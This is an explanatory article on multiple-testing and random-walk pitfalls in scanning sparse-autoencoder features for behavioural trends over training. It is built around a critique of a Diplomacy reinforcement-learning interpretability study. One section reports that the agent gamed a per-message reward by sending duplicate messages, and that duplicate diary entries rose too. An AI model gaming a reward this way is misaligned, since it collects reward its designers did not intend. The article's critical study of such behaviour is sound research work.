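# False discoveries when scanning thousands of behavioral features for trends over AI training

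## What did one published scan of a training run do and find?

Training changes a large language model (LLM) through a series of updates to its weights, called training steps. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. A trend scan looks for changes in behavior over training by testing every feature in a large set for association with training step, with no features chosen beforehand. A feature is anything that software can score on every transcript of the model's output, such as a keyword count or the activity of a unit inside a neural network. A scan of thousands of features can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but some of the trends it reports will be false discoveries. They can come from chance, from accidents of one training run, from a change in the measurement or from a wrong name for a real pattern.

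Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a trend scan on an AI agent learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe and players negotiate before moving simultaneously. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which rewards for a model's actions determine how its weights change. The "full-press" version lets players write whatever they like to each other. The agent played France. It sent messages, kept a diary and gave orders to its armies through tool calls, and its reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during a movement phase.

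### From game logs to hypotheses

The team had a total of 6,400 game records from two training runs of 25 steps each (the paper calls a step a "batch"). The reward kept climbing in one run and flattened out in the other. The scan used 900 records from the successful run, 36 per step. Each record was around 50,000 tokens before any trimming.

Yan and colleagues took the features from a separate model rather than from the agent itself. They gave the records to Google's language model Gemma 3 27B and passed its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, through a pretrained sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that re-expresses activations as many units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit ideally stands for one concept, and this SAE had about 262,000 of them. The team masked out the game's replies and the instructions, so the scan measured only the agent's own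 text, as processed by Gemma. Gemma stayed the same from the first training step to the last, so a feature could not rise merely because Gemma had changed.

To score a feature, the team reduced its activations over a whole record to one number, such as their sum. They then measured how that number changed with training step, for instance by Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and so detects any steady rise, straight or curved. Different choices at the two stages gave eight scores per feature. An appendix compares the eight by how many of the resulting hypotheses later passed the team's test. Sum with Spearman did best, but the other scores found qualitatively different features, so the team kept pooling all eight. That makes about 2.1 million scores, enough for many to be high by chance alone, and the paper applies no correction for multiple tests at this or any later stage.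 In this run, about 60% of features correlate positively with training step.

Next, an LLM read passages where a top-ranked feature fired, described what they had in common, and rated the feature from 1 to 5 on several scales, including "interestingness". The team usually dropped features that scored below 3 on that scale. A second LLM pass, called Meta-Autointerp, grouped the remaining features into themes, or "meta-features", and wrote a hypothesis for each. One hypothesis was that agents increasingly adopt imperial personas as training progresses. The prompt for this pass asked for descriptions concrete enough for a monitor to tell early samples from late ones, and the team later graded the descriptions on that same task.

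For comparison, the team ran a second pipeline without an SAE. An LLM summarized each record, then combined each step's summaries into one, then proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses about what had changed. The prompt for the last stage included a sample answer about an aggressive and defiant tone, with frequent ultimatums and rejected demands. One of the resulting hypotheses, "Increasing Diplomatic Aggression", also describes a defiant tone with ultimatums and rejected demands. The trend may well be real, since the SAE pipeline also found more ultimatums, but this hypothesis is weak evidence for it because the LLM could have taken it from the sample answer rather than the games.

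### Emperors, duplicates and a missing tool call

Four features that make up a Napoleonic role-play theme rose over the run, and the features for "empire" and "royal titles" jumped together at step 13. Yan and colleagues checked this pattern without the SAE. They had an LLM write 20 to 50 keywords per feature, counted those words in the agent's messages and diary entries, and corrected for length. They also used a separate embedding model to measure how close the text was to each feature's label. Both measures followed the activations closely, so the SAE had not invented the pattern, and this agent did write more like an emperor by the end. But the keyword counts come from the same run, so they can't establish whether the trend would appear in a second one.

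The agent received a bonus for every message, so sending the same message twice earned extra reward, and a feature for duplicate messages rose late in training. While investigating this by hand, the team noticed that duplicate diary entries had also risen, although diary entries earned nothing. Pattern matching on the raw text confirmed both counts. The team calls this reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend, and suggests that the habit spread to a similar action that earned no reward. The counts are about as well supported as anything in the paper, but the explanation is less certain. The same scan produced a hypothesis that garbled text became more common as training went on, and a model that was becoming more repetitive in general would duplicate both messages and diary entries, regardless of reward. A training run without the message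 bonus would distinguish between the two explanations.

A third finding came from comparing the failed run with the good one. At each step, the team trained a logistic regression on 20 features to predict which of the two runs a record came from. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random record from one run above a random record from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC rose quickly from step 6, passing 0.8, and was close to 1 after step 9. The rewards of the two runs diverged only at step 9. Most of the separation came from one feature, which activates on the tool call that ends a phase of the game. Only the agent in the good run learned to make that call.

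Someone could have caught this failure three steps early. But any two runs come to differ in some way, so a classifier that can tell them apart gives no warning by itself. The researchers knew which run was the bad one because they had seen how both ended. The three-step lead is also a single observation. Counting uses of the phase-ending call would have given the same signal, but only to someone who already suspected that call. This is the argument for scanning.

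### A check that a flat feature can pass

Yan and colleagues used LLM judges to test whether the hypotheses were right in general. A judge saw two 250-token passages, one from the first five steps and one from the last five, and had to say which came later (or earlier). It answered once without help and once with the hypothesis as a hint. The team then applied McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the hint changed the outcome, to check whether wrong answers turned right more often than right ones turned wrong. A hypothesis counted as significant if the hint helped at p < 0.05. 90% of the meta-features passed, compared with 45% of single SAE features and 21% of the summarizer's hypotheses.

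Those percentages fit 18 of 20, 9 of 20 and 3 of 14, where the totals match the numbers of hypotheses the team showed to experts in another part of the study. If those are the right counts, an average of only about 0.5 hypotheses out of 20 would pass by chance, so the missing correction for multiple tests matters little at this stage.

In the main mode, which the team calls hypothesis-random, they took the passage on the side that the hypothesis favors from places where the feature had fired, and picked the other passage at random. If the hypothesis is that imperial talk increases, the late passage contains imperial talk by construction, and the early passage probably does not, since most features are rare. A judge who has read the hypothesis would pick the imperial passage as the later one and be right, even if imperial talk had stayed level for all 25 steps.

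Let E be the share of early passages that contain the behavior and L the share of late ones. Suppose the judge follows the hint whenever exactly one passage contains the behavior and guesses otherwise. Under hypothesis-random sampling, the judge's accuracy is 1 − E/2, which does not depend on L. If the behavior occurs in 2% of passages at every stage of training, the judge therefore scores 99%. When both passages are random, accuracy is 1/2 + (L − E)/2, which is 50% for a behavior whose frequency does not change. Detecting a trend this way takes many comparisons, because even a behavior that triples from 2% to 6% of passages raises accuracy by only two points, to 52%.

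The paper also reports the average gain in accuracy from the hint under the fair version of the test, random-both, which uses fully random passages. For single SAE features, the gain was 8.0 points in the main version, hypothesis-random, and 7.0 in random-both. For the summarizer's hypotheses, it was 8.3 points in both versions. The paper uses hypothesis-random for its headline result because that version matched the human study and random-both needs more samples.

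This comparison answers part of the objection. A hint about a trend that does not exist can hardly help on random passages, so at least some of the hypotheses must describe differences between this run's early and late text. But the comparison has no separate row for meta-features, which produced the 90% figure. It also gives only averages, and a few strong hypotheses could produce an average gain of seven points even if many others described no real trend. How many would stay significant under fair sampling is unknown. The gain is also oddly large, because by the formula, seven points requires the share of passages showing a behavior to rise by 14 percentage points, which is a lot for a single sparse feature. The judges may have taken the hints loosely, as a cue that later text is grander or more forceful, without looking for the specific thing named. Random passages from one run also cannot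 show whether a trend is peculiar to that run.

The ablations give another reason for doubt. The share of meta-features that passed stayed about the same when the team left out the interestingness filter, or scored features against reward or the difference between the two runs instead of training step. Adding four more SAEs and two more versions of the data moved it from 90% to 94%. This stability could mean the results are robust, but it could also mean the test passes nearly everything. A negative control, meaning a comparison in which no real effect exists, would distinguish the two. The team could shuffle the step numbers, rerun the whole pipeline, and count the hypotheses that came out "significant". None of the ablations does this, and by the arithmetic above, many hypotheses would pass even on shuffled data.

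### Three judges on the same pairs

Three judges from different model families assessed each pair, and the team pooled their answers, citing the judges' agreement as justification. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.04 without the hypothesis and 0.61 with it. The team took this increase as a sign that the hypothesis carries a genuine shared signal. But the increase is a problem for a significance test, because three judges who apply the same hypothesis to the same two passages will tend to be right or wrong together, which makes their answers closer to one observation than to three.

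Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such dependence reduces the evidence from a panel of judges. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Three frontier models from three different providers had error correlations averaging 0.56 on a standard set of preference pairs, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In one example with ten weaker judges and 100 pairs, the same 1,000 votes gave a just-significant z = 2.03 when each vote counted separately, but a non-significant z = 1.52 when each pair counted once. Similarly, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes on language inference tasks.

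This correction can be roughly estimated for the Diplomacy study, which tests how a judge's correctness changes when the hint arrives. If the two kappas are treated as correlations, and the answers with and without the hint are assumed to be otherwise unrelated and equally variable, the changes correlate between judges at about 0.33. Three judges then provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. If the pooled test counted every answer as a separate observation, a hypothesis at exactly p = 0.05 would have a corrected p of about 0.13, and only hypotheses with a pooled p below roughly 0.012 would remain significant. Pooling therefore exaggerates the evidence, but it is a smaller defect than the choice of passages, which changes what the evidence is about.

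The agreement figures do not quite fit with the average gain from the hint. With the hint, all three judges agreed on 71% of pairs and were right on 97% of those, which makes 69% of all pairs correct. The split pairs must add at least roughly 10 points more. If the hint added only about eight points, the judges were already right about 70% of the time without it. That is hard to reconcile with the unaided judges' kappa of 0.04 unless the order of the passages was predictable. More likely, the agreement figures describe an easier set of pairs than the average gains do.

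### What people made of the hypotheses

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which pipeline had produced them. They answered yes or no to whether each hypothesis was clear and whether it helped them understand how the agent had changed. The summarizer's hypotheses got the best ratings, followed by meta-features and then single features. The summarizer had done worst in the judge test, so hypotheses that experts rate highly do not necessarily distinguish early text from late text.

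A larger study gave the judges' task to people. Yan and colleagues collected 277 responses from 32 volunteers on 18 hypotheses, 12 from meta-features and 6 from the summarizer, with five pairs of passages for each. Participants judged five pairs unaided, then judged the same five with a hypothesis shown. Accuracy rose above the unaided baseline with seven of the 12 meta-features and one of the six summarizer hypotheses. It rose to 100% with "Spheres of Sovereignty", about possessive talk of territory, and to 83% with "Imperial Roleplay". It fell to 20% with "Foreign Language Diplomacy" and to 0% with the summarizer's "Decreasing Tool Friction". Yan and colleagues conclude that even helpful-looking features "may be worse than useless to humans".

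The individual scores are less reliable than that list suggests. The results table subtracts the same 48% baseline from every hypothesis's accuracy, although the design supplied a matched baseline for each hypothesis's own pairs. A hypothesis therefore scores higher if its five pairs were easy and lower if they were hard. Each accuracy is also based on only about eight answers. Eight coin flips usually come up heads between 13% and 84% of the time, and only three of the 18 hypotheses fall outside that range. Chance alone would put about one there, so three is more than expected, but far too few to separate the good hypotheses from the bad.

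The average across all 18 hypotheses is more reliable. Accuracy was about 48% with a hint, the same as without one. This is worse than it looks, because the human study also used passages where the feature had fired, so a reader who could recognize the behavior should have scored far above chance whether or not the trend was real. Either the readers could not use the descriptions or the descriptions did not fit the passages, and there are signs of both. All three hypotheses that described a decrease scored 25% or lower, so people may have read them backwards. The paper explains the failure of "Foreign Language Diplomacy" by noting that several of its pairs contained no foreign language. If the feature still fired in those passages, it was responding to something else and its name was wrong.

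### The prompting experiment

The last check tested whether the discovered behaviors were useful in play. The team had an untrained Qwen3 model play France and added to its instructions ten behaviors that had supposedly increased over training, each with three example passages from the logs. They report ten games with the additions and ten without. The mean score was 43.65 with the additions (standard deviation 8.06) and 38.20 without them (standard deviation 2.24), a gain of 14.2%. A two-sided t-test gave t = 2.91 and p = 0.006.

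Those figures are inconsistent. The t statistic is the difference in means divided by its standard error. With ten games per arm, the standard error is the square root of (8.06² + 2.24²)/10, or 2.65, so t = 5.45 / 2.65 = 2.06. That gives a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on whether the test assumes equal variances, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. With 20 games per arm, the same means and deviations give the reported t of 2.91 and p of 0.006. Someone may have entered the total of 20 games as the size of each arm, or perhaps the team played 40 games and the text is wrong. The appendix on this experiment includes the full prompt but not the number of games, and the revised version of 30 November 2026 still has the mismatch.

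Even 40 games would leave the cause of the gain uncertain, because the control agent got only the standard instructions. The gain could come from the ten behaviors or from having a long prompt full of competent Diplomacy messages. The paper describes the ten as SAE meta-features, but the last two, a focus on attacking Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses from the summarizer. Some of the examples also fit their headings poorly. One of the three under private diary reflections on manipulation is a public announcement to all powers. The experiment also tests whether the behaviors help an agent win, while the scan claims that they became more common in training. Ultimatums, for example, might win games without having become more common, and the reverse might be true of the Napoleonic titles.

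## How many features would pass by chance, and how is that controlled?

The sparse autoencoder in the Diplomacy scan has 262,144 features. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis (here, no trend) is true. If training had changed nothing and someone tested every feature for a trend at p < 0.05, about one in twenty, or 13,100, would therefore pass by chance. Yan and colleagues used eight scores, which would raise the number of chance passes to about 105,000, but many of these would be the same feature passing under several scores. If the scores were independent, about 88,000 features would pass at least once. The scores overlap a lot, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 13,100.

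The team picked the top-ranked features rather than every feature with a p-value below 0.05, but a ranking produces top features even when nothing has changed. If the 900 game records are independent, the Spearman correlation between an unchanging feature and training step varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.033. The largest of 262,144 such correlations would typically be about 0.15. A cutoff of about 0.17 would limit the chance of any false finding to 5%. With 2.1 million tests, eight times as many, the cutoff would rise only to about 0.19. An error in the standard deviation would matter far more, because every cutoff is proportional to it.

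### Ten p-values, four corrections

The table shows the results of four standard corrections on ten invented p-values, six of them below 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting at least one false finding. Benjamini–Hochberg and Storey's q-value limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. All four use a target of 5%.

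| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.059 |
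| 7 | 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.75 |
| **Features that pass** | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests to get the p-value cutoff for each one. With ten tests, each has at most a 0.005 chance of a false positive, so the chance of any false positive is at most 0.05, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. For 262,144 features, the cutoff is 1.9 × 10⁻⁷.

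With ten features, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Once a feature has passed, either its trend is real and at most nine nulls remain, or an error has already happened and further errors don't affect the family-wise error rate. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never passes fewer features. The gain is tiny in a large scan, because with 262,144 features, 1,000 passes lower the divisor only to 261,144.

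*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results instead of trying to avoid every error. For ten tests, its procedure compares the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/10, finds the largest rank that meets its cutoff, and accepts everything up to that rank. In the table, rank 3 misses its cutoff but passes because rank 4 meets its cutoff. A cutoff of 0.019 lets through at most 0.19 chance findings on average across the ten tests, and four features pass, so about 4.8% of the list should be false. At 0.029, five pass and the estimate is 0.29/5, or 5.8%, which is above the 5% limit. In the paper's example, a heart attack trial with 15 comparisons, three results pass Bonferroni and a fourth, lower mortality, passes only the new procedure.

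Benjamini–Hochberg treats all ten features as possible nulls. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, estimate how many are actually null. P-values of null features spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the four values above 0.5 suggest about eight nulls. The estimated error at rank 5 falls to 0.8 × 5.8%, or 4.6%, and a fifth feature passes. A feature's q-value is the lowest FDR at which it would make the list, which is why ranks 3 and 4 share one. The method needs many features and only weak dependence between them. Ten features are far too few, since a single p-value falling below 0.5 would change the estimate from eight nulls to six.

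An FDR is an average over all the flagged features, and those near the cutoff are more likely to be false than that average. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, compared the activity of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer and found that a gene at the edge of the list was about twice as likely to be false as the list as a whole. The corrections also don't prevent real effects from being missed. Efron estimated that roughly 420 genes truly differed, but only 51 stood out enough to report, and he expected a repeat of the study to list about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the original ones. Two trend scans could likewise flag different features and both be mostly right.

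Passing a correction also doesn't mean that a feature has much effect on the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used Benjamini–Hochberg to select 39 SAE features associated with a language model's answers about which language people speak in a country. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish" for Turkey, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after their main analysis, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The association can still be real in such a case, but a correction only addresses whether sampling could have produced it.

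### False findings that arrive together

SAE features are far from independent. Several may respond to overlapping concepts, and a large SAE often splits one broad concept into many narrow features. If a few late Diplomacy games had happened to use imperial language, the features for "empire" and "royal titles" would have risen together.

Dependence of this kind doesn't change the average number of chance findings, but it makes the number vary more from scan to scan. With 262,144 unchanging features and a cutoff of p < 0.001, the expected number of false findings is 262. If the features are independent, nearly every scan would give between 210 and 310. If they come in groups of 100 that always move together, the average is still 262, but about 7% of scans would return nothing and one in eight would return 500 or more. Someone who saw 500 related features rise would naturally conclude that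 at least some of the trends were real, even though all of them were noise.

Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, measured the effect on biological data. They shuffled the group labels of real datasets, or simulated similar ones, so that every null hypothesis was true, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg. More than 95% of datasets usually gave no findings, as the guarantee requires. In the rest, the procedure sometimes flagged as many as 20% of all features, and up to 85% in one set of about 65 metabolites. When there are no real effects, controlling the FDR at 5% means that most scans report nothing and every finding in the others is false. As Benjamini and Hochberg noted, no procedure can guarantee a low share of false findings in each individual scan, because a single finding makes the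 share 100% if there is nothing to find.

The same problem is milder when some effects are real. Efron simulated 3,000 correlated features, of which 300 had a true effect, and ran Benjamini–Hochberg 1,000 times at an FDR of 10%. On average, 9.1% of the discoveries were false, which is within the 10% limit. But the average was 3% in the simulations where the scores were most tightly bunched and 29% where they were most spread out. Researchers can see that spread in their own data, so they can often tell when a nominal 10% is too optimistic for their scan.

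Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it in 2001 to a form of positive dependence, where a small p-value for one null feature never makes small p-values elsewhere less likely. Overlapping SAE features mostly fit that description. But the Diplomacy team kept at most the 100 most active features for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a feature that fires more can displace another from the list, and the extended proof does not cover that kind of dependence.

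Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that holds under any dependence between the tests. It divides each cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For the ten p-values above, the divisor is 2.9 and only one feature would pass. For 262,144 tests, the divisor is 13.1, which would raise the required correlation from about 0.12 to 0.14 in a scan where 1,000 features pass. Kanduri and colleagues recommend this version as a compromise. In their tests, it made large bursts of false findings rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them, and it detected fewer real effects. They also suggest checking whether the findings correlate strongly with each other, and repeating the analysis on data with no effect to count how many findings appear.

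The best-known false cluster comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, at p < 0.001 and counted only groups of at least three neighbors. Sixteen voxels passed, some of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would put about eight below that threshold before the neighbor rule removed any. None of the sixteen survived when the team controlled either the FDR or the family-wise error rate, even at a lenient 25%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this the easy case, since a standard correction removes it. The neighbor rule was meant to screen out noise, but adjacent voxels share noise, so it offers less protection than it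 seems to. Treating a theme as real because several related features rose together has the same weakness.

### Shuffling the training steps

Bonferroni pays for 262,144 separate tests even if the features behave like only 10,000. The permutation method that Westfall and Young published in 1993 lets the data set the price. For a trend scan it would work as follows:

1. Shuffle the step labels among the records, leaving each record's feature scores intact.
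2. Recompute the correlation with step for every feature and keep only the largest.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. Report the features whose real correlation exceeds 95% of those maxima.

If nothing has changed over training, the maximum from the real data comes from the same distribution as the maximums from the shuffles, so the chance of any false finding is about 5%. Duplicate features stay duplicates in every shuffle, so they don't raise the maximum. This makes the cutoff lower than Bonferroni's when features overlap.

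The p-value can depend heavily on what is shuffled. Efron describes a set of 15 related genes whose average score looked high. Comparing it with random sets of 15 genes gave a p-value of 0.002. Shuffling the patients instead, which keeps the correlations between genes, gave 0.048. Testing the four Napoleonic features against random sets of four would likewise make the p-value too small, because random features do not move together.

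The method requires exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis, swapping labels does not change the probability of any possible dataset. The Diplomacy records do not obviously satisfy this. The games at one step came in groups that shared a random seed for the other players, and the scan used six games from each of six groups. If the opponents in one group provoked grand speeches, all six records from that group would contain them. Shuffling single records breaks up these groups and so underestimates the size of chance correlations. Shuffling whole steps keeps the groups intact but requires the steps to be exchangeable, which autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby points in a series to resemble each other, rules out. Kanduri and colleagues warn that simple label shuffling may fail when the effect of interest is a change in a trajectory, which is what a trend scan looks for.

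### Why geneticists settled on 5 × 10⁻⁸

Geneticists faced this problem on a large scale. Until the mid-2000s, they often picked a few candidate genes with a plausible biological link to a disease and tested them in small samples at p < 0.05. A 2002 review by Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues found that of 166 associations studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

Such a record is unsurprising. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 affects the disease and a study detects a true effect 80% of the time. Then 1,000 tests at a 5% significance threshold yield about 50 false findings and 0.8 true ones. Each team ran only a few tests, but the field ran thousands, and positive results were easier to publish. Choosing hypotheses beforehand did not help much, because most of the hypotheses were wrong and the threshold was lax.

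Genome-wide association studies test variants across the whole genome instead of preselected candidates, much as a trend scan tests every feature. Their usual threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸, is 0.05 divided by a million, which is roughly the number of independent common variants after accounting for neighboring variants that tend to be inherited together. The threshold stays the same however many variants a study measures, so teams don't have to choose their own corrections. Trend scans have no comparable standard. A Bonferroni cutoff for the Diplomacy scan would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ for one score per feature and 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ for all eight scores, about as strict as the genetic threshold.

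A strict threshold offers little protection if the null distribution is wrong. When the patients in a study differ in ancestry from the healthy controls, every variant that is more common in one population looks associated with the disease. Geneticists check for this with the genomic inflation factor, which is the median squared z-score (a z-score is a result divided by its standard error) divided by 0.455, the value expected when no variant has an effect. A factor of 1.2 means that the median squared score is 20% larger than expected, and an early remedy was to divide every squared score by 1.2. But the factor also rose in large, careful studies of traits such as height, because thousands of variants have tiny effects. On its own, the factor can't distinguish a biased study from a trait that most of the genome influences slightly.

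### When most of the features move

Efron generalized this check into the empirical null, a bell curve fitted to the central peak of the observed z-scores. It replaces the curve that null features follow in theory, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Efron assumes that most features in the central peak are null and looks for features that stand out from the fitted curve.

Switching from the theoretical null to the empirical null can reverse a result. In a study of 15 breast cancer patients, some with mutations in the gene BRCA1 and others in BRCA2, the switch reduced the number of differing genes found by Benjamini–Hochberg from 107 to zero. In an HIV study it raised the count from 22 to 180, because the central peak was narrower than theory predicts. Storey and Tibshirani had analyzed the same breast cancer data and estimated that at least 33% of genes differed. They attributed the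 unusually wide spread of scores to many real differences, while Efron suspected a fault in the null. Some direct evidence supports Efron. Measurements from the first four BRCA2 patients were strongly correlated with each other, as were those from the last four, which suggests a problem in the laboratory. Shuffling the patients did not reveal this problem, because the shuffled scores followed the theoretical curve almost exactly.

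The same puzzle arises in the Diplomacy scan. Its correlations with training step form a roughly normal curve with about 60% above zero, so the center is a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the theoretical null predicts. If training moves most features a little, nearly all of them are "non-null", and testing whether each correlation is exactly zero is of little interest. Suppose the true correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. A scan of 900 independent records would find about 1,000 features past the Bonferroni cutoff, and a scan of all 3,200 records from the run would find more than 21,000. The true correlations would be the same in both scans, and nearly all the findings would be real changes, but most would be too small to care about.

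An empirical null makes sense here if the aim is to find features that moved unusually far. The fitted curve would absorb the general movement and widen as the number of records grew, so a larger sample would not by itself make trivial changes stand out. But an empirical null does not show that the remaining features stayed the same. Efron assumes that at least 90% of features are uninteresting, which an analyst would have to defend for a training run. If training changed the agent's whole manner of speaking and shifted 40% of the features, the fitted curve could hide the most important change in the run. A scan should therefore report the curve's center and width as findings. Where effects vary continuously, with no clear cluster of null features, Efron suggests estimating their sizes instead of testing them.

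### Tests that nobody counted

All these corrections depend on counting every test that was run. Suppose a team runs Benjamini–Hochberg at the 5% level separately under eight scoring methods and publishes the longest list. If nothing has changed and the eight methods are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 34% instead of 5%. Trying several thresholds has a similar effect. Storey and Tibshirani found that three of four prominent genomics papers had used four or more cutoffs, though those papers did report them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes looser practices in SAE research, including picking features that look interpretable and reporting correlations without any correction.

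Using the data to make a choice is fine when the correction covers that choice. Benjamini–Hochberg picks its cutoff after seeing the p-values, but it does so by a rule that its proof takes into account. Westfall and Young's method could similarly cover the choice among the eight Diplomacy scores. It would compute all eight after each shuffle and record the smallest p-value across every feature and score. A real result would count only if its p-value were smaller than nearly all of those recorded from the shuffles.

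Filtering after the correction is harder to account for. If 1,000 features pass at an FDR of 5%, about 50 should be false. Suppose an LLM or a researcher then keeps the 20 most interesting. If how interesting a feature seems is unrelated to whether its trend is real, about one of the 20 will be false. But real trends often have dull causes, and chance patterns can be very strange, so selecting for surprise may also select for error, and the 5% rate no longer applies to the 20 features that people read about.

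Some choices don't look like tests, such as which layer to read, which records to drop, or how many steps count as "early". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a brain-imaging project in which different research groups analyzed the same data to answer the same question and got different results, which can happen without anyone cheating. Yan and colleagues reported their ablations, so a reader can roughly count the alternatives they tried. Specifying the score, cutoff and filter in a written plan before the scan would make that count exact for the main analysis, and anything tried later could still be reported as exploratory.

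## Why do so many features correlate with training step?

A correction for multiple tests only works if the p-values it uses are right, and ordinary trend tests give wrong p-values for a training run because the model at each step is the previous model plus a small update. In reinforcement learning, that update depends on which games the agent happened to play. Suppose the agent used grand titles in a few games that it won for other reasons. The update makes grand titles slightly more likely, and the next update starts from there. If nothing in the reward counteracts the habit, such accidents accumulate, and a feature can end up far from where it began even though nothing consistently pushed it in that direction.

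The simplest model of this is a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random change that averages zero. Some evidence suggests that training resembles one. In 2018, Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tracked the weights of three image classifiers, including a large one, through training and found that the paths looked like random walks with drift, a constant push added at each step. They studied weights rather than behavior, and their result doesn't show how much of any one feature's movement comes from drift.

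When a feature drifts upward during a training run, the change in behavior is real. The agent does use more titles by the end, and sampling more transcripts from the same checkpoints, however carefully, would only confirm the increase. But this is run-specific drift, a real change in one run that the training method does not reliably cause. The feature could just as easily have fallen in another run, so it is a mistake to attribute the rise to the training method.

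### A trend in the digits of π

The first 25 digits of π can represent 25 training steps. If a feature starts at zero, rises by one for every odd digit and falls by one for every even digit, it takes the values 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 7, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3.

The series has a correlation of 0.48 with step number. For 25 independent points, any correlation beyond 0.40 is significant at the 5% level, and the ordinary test gives this series p = 0.015. But about two-thirds of 25-step random walks correlate with time at least this strongly, in either direction, so the p-value under a random-walk null is around 0.67.

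Shuffling the steps gives almost exactly the same wrong p-value. A shuffle keeps the 25 values but destroys their order, so an 8 can land next to a 1, which never happens in a series that moves by one at a time. The correlations of the shuffled series vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.20, and few reach 0.48. Shuffling tests whether the values are in random order, and the values of a smooth series are not, whether or not it has a trend.

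Random walks correlate with time because slow movements dominate them. On average, about 61% of a long walk's variance comes from a single rise or fall shaped like half a cosine wave, which has an absolute correlation of 0.99 with time. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) fitted straight lines to random walks with no trend and found that the lines explained around 44% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.44) at any sample length. R² here is the squared correlation with time, so a typical absolute correlation is about 0.66. The theoretical average R² for an infinitely long walk is 0.43, close to their result.

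Nelson and Kang also report that the residuals, the gaps between the series and the fitted line, vary only about 14% as much as the original series. This would be consistent with an R² of 0.44, which leaves 56% of the variation around the mean, if the 14% is relative to variation around the walk's starting point instead. In a long walk, the average squared distance from the fitted line is 2/15, or about 13%, of the average squared distance from the start.

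They write in their abstract that conventional tests are strongly biased toward finding a trend, but they don't give the size of the bias there. We can calculate the probability of a false trend by treating the random walk as continuous, which is accurate enough here. A nominal 5% test finds a trend in about 74% of random walks with 25 steps and about 88% of those with 100. The error rate rises with more steps because the test's correlation cutoff shrinks, while the walk's correlation with time does not shrink. Keeping the error rate at 5% would require a cutoff of about 0.94 at any length.

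### What drift does to a scan of 900 records

The Diplomacy scan correlated individual game records with training step, so noise between records diluted any drift. The number of false discoveries depends heavily on how much. Suppose random drift accounts for a tenth of the variation between records in every feature. The correlation across records is then 0.32 times the correlation between the underlying random walk and time. With the Bonferroni correction, the strictest standard one, the cutoff for 262,144 features and 900 records was about 0.17, so a feature passes if its walk correlates with time at 0.54 or more. About 62% of random walks do, so some 160,000 features would pass because of drift alone. If drift accounts for only 1% of the variation, the largest correlation it can produce is 0.10, and no feature would pass because of drift alone.

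Analyzing more games makes this worse. With all 3,200 records from the run, the cutoff falls to about 0.09, and the share of drifting features that pass in the 10% case rises to about 82%.

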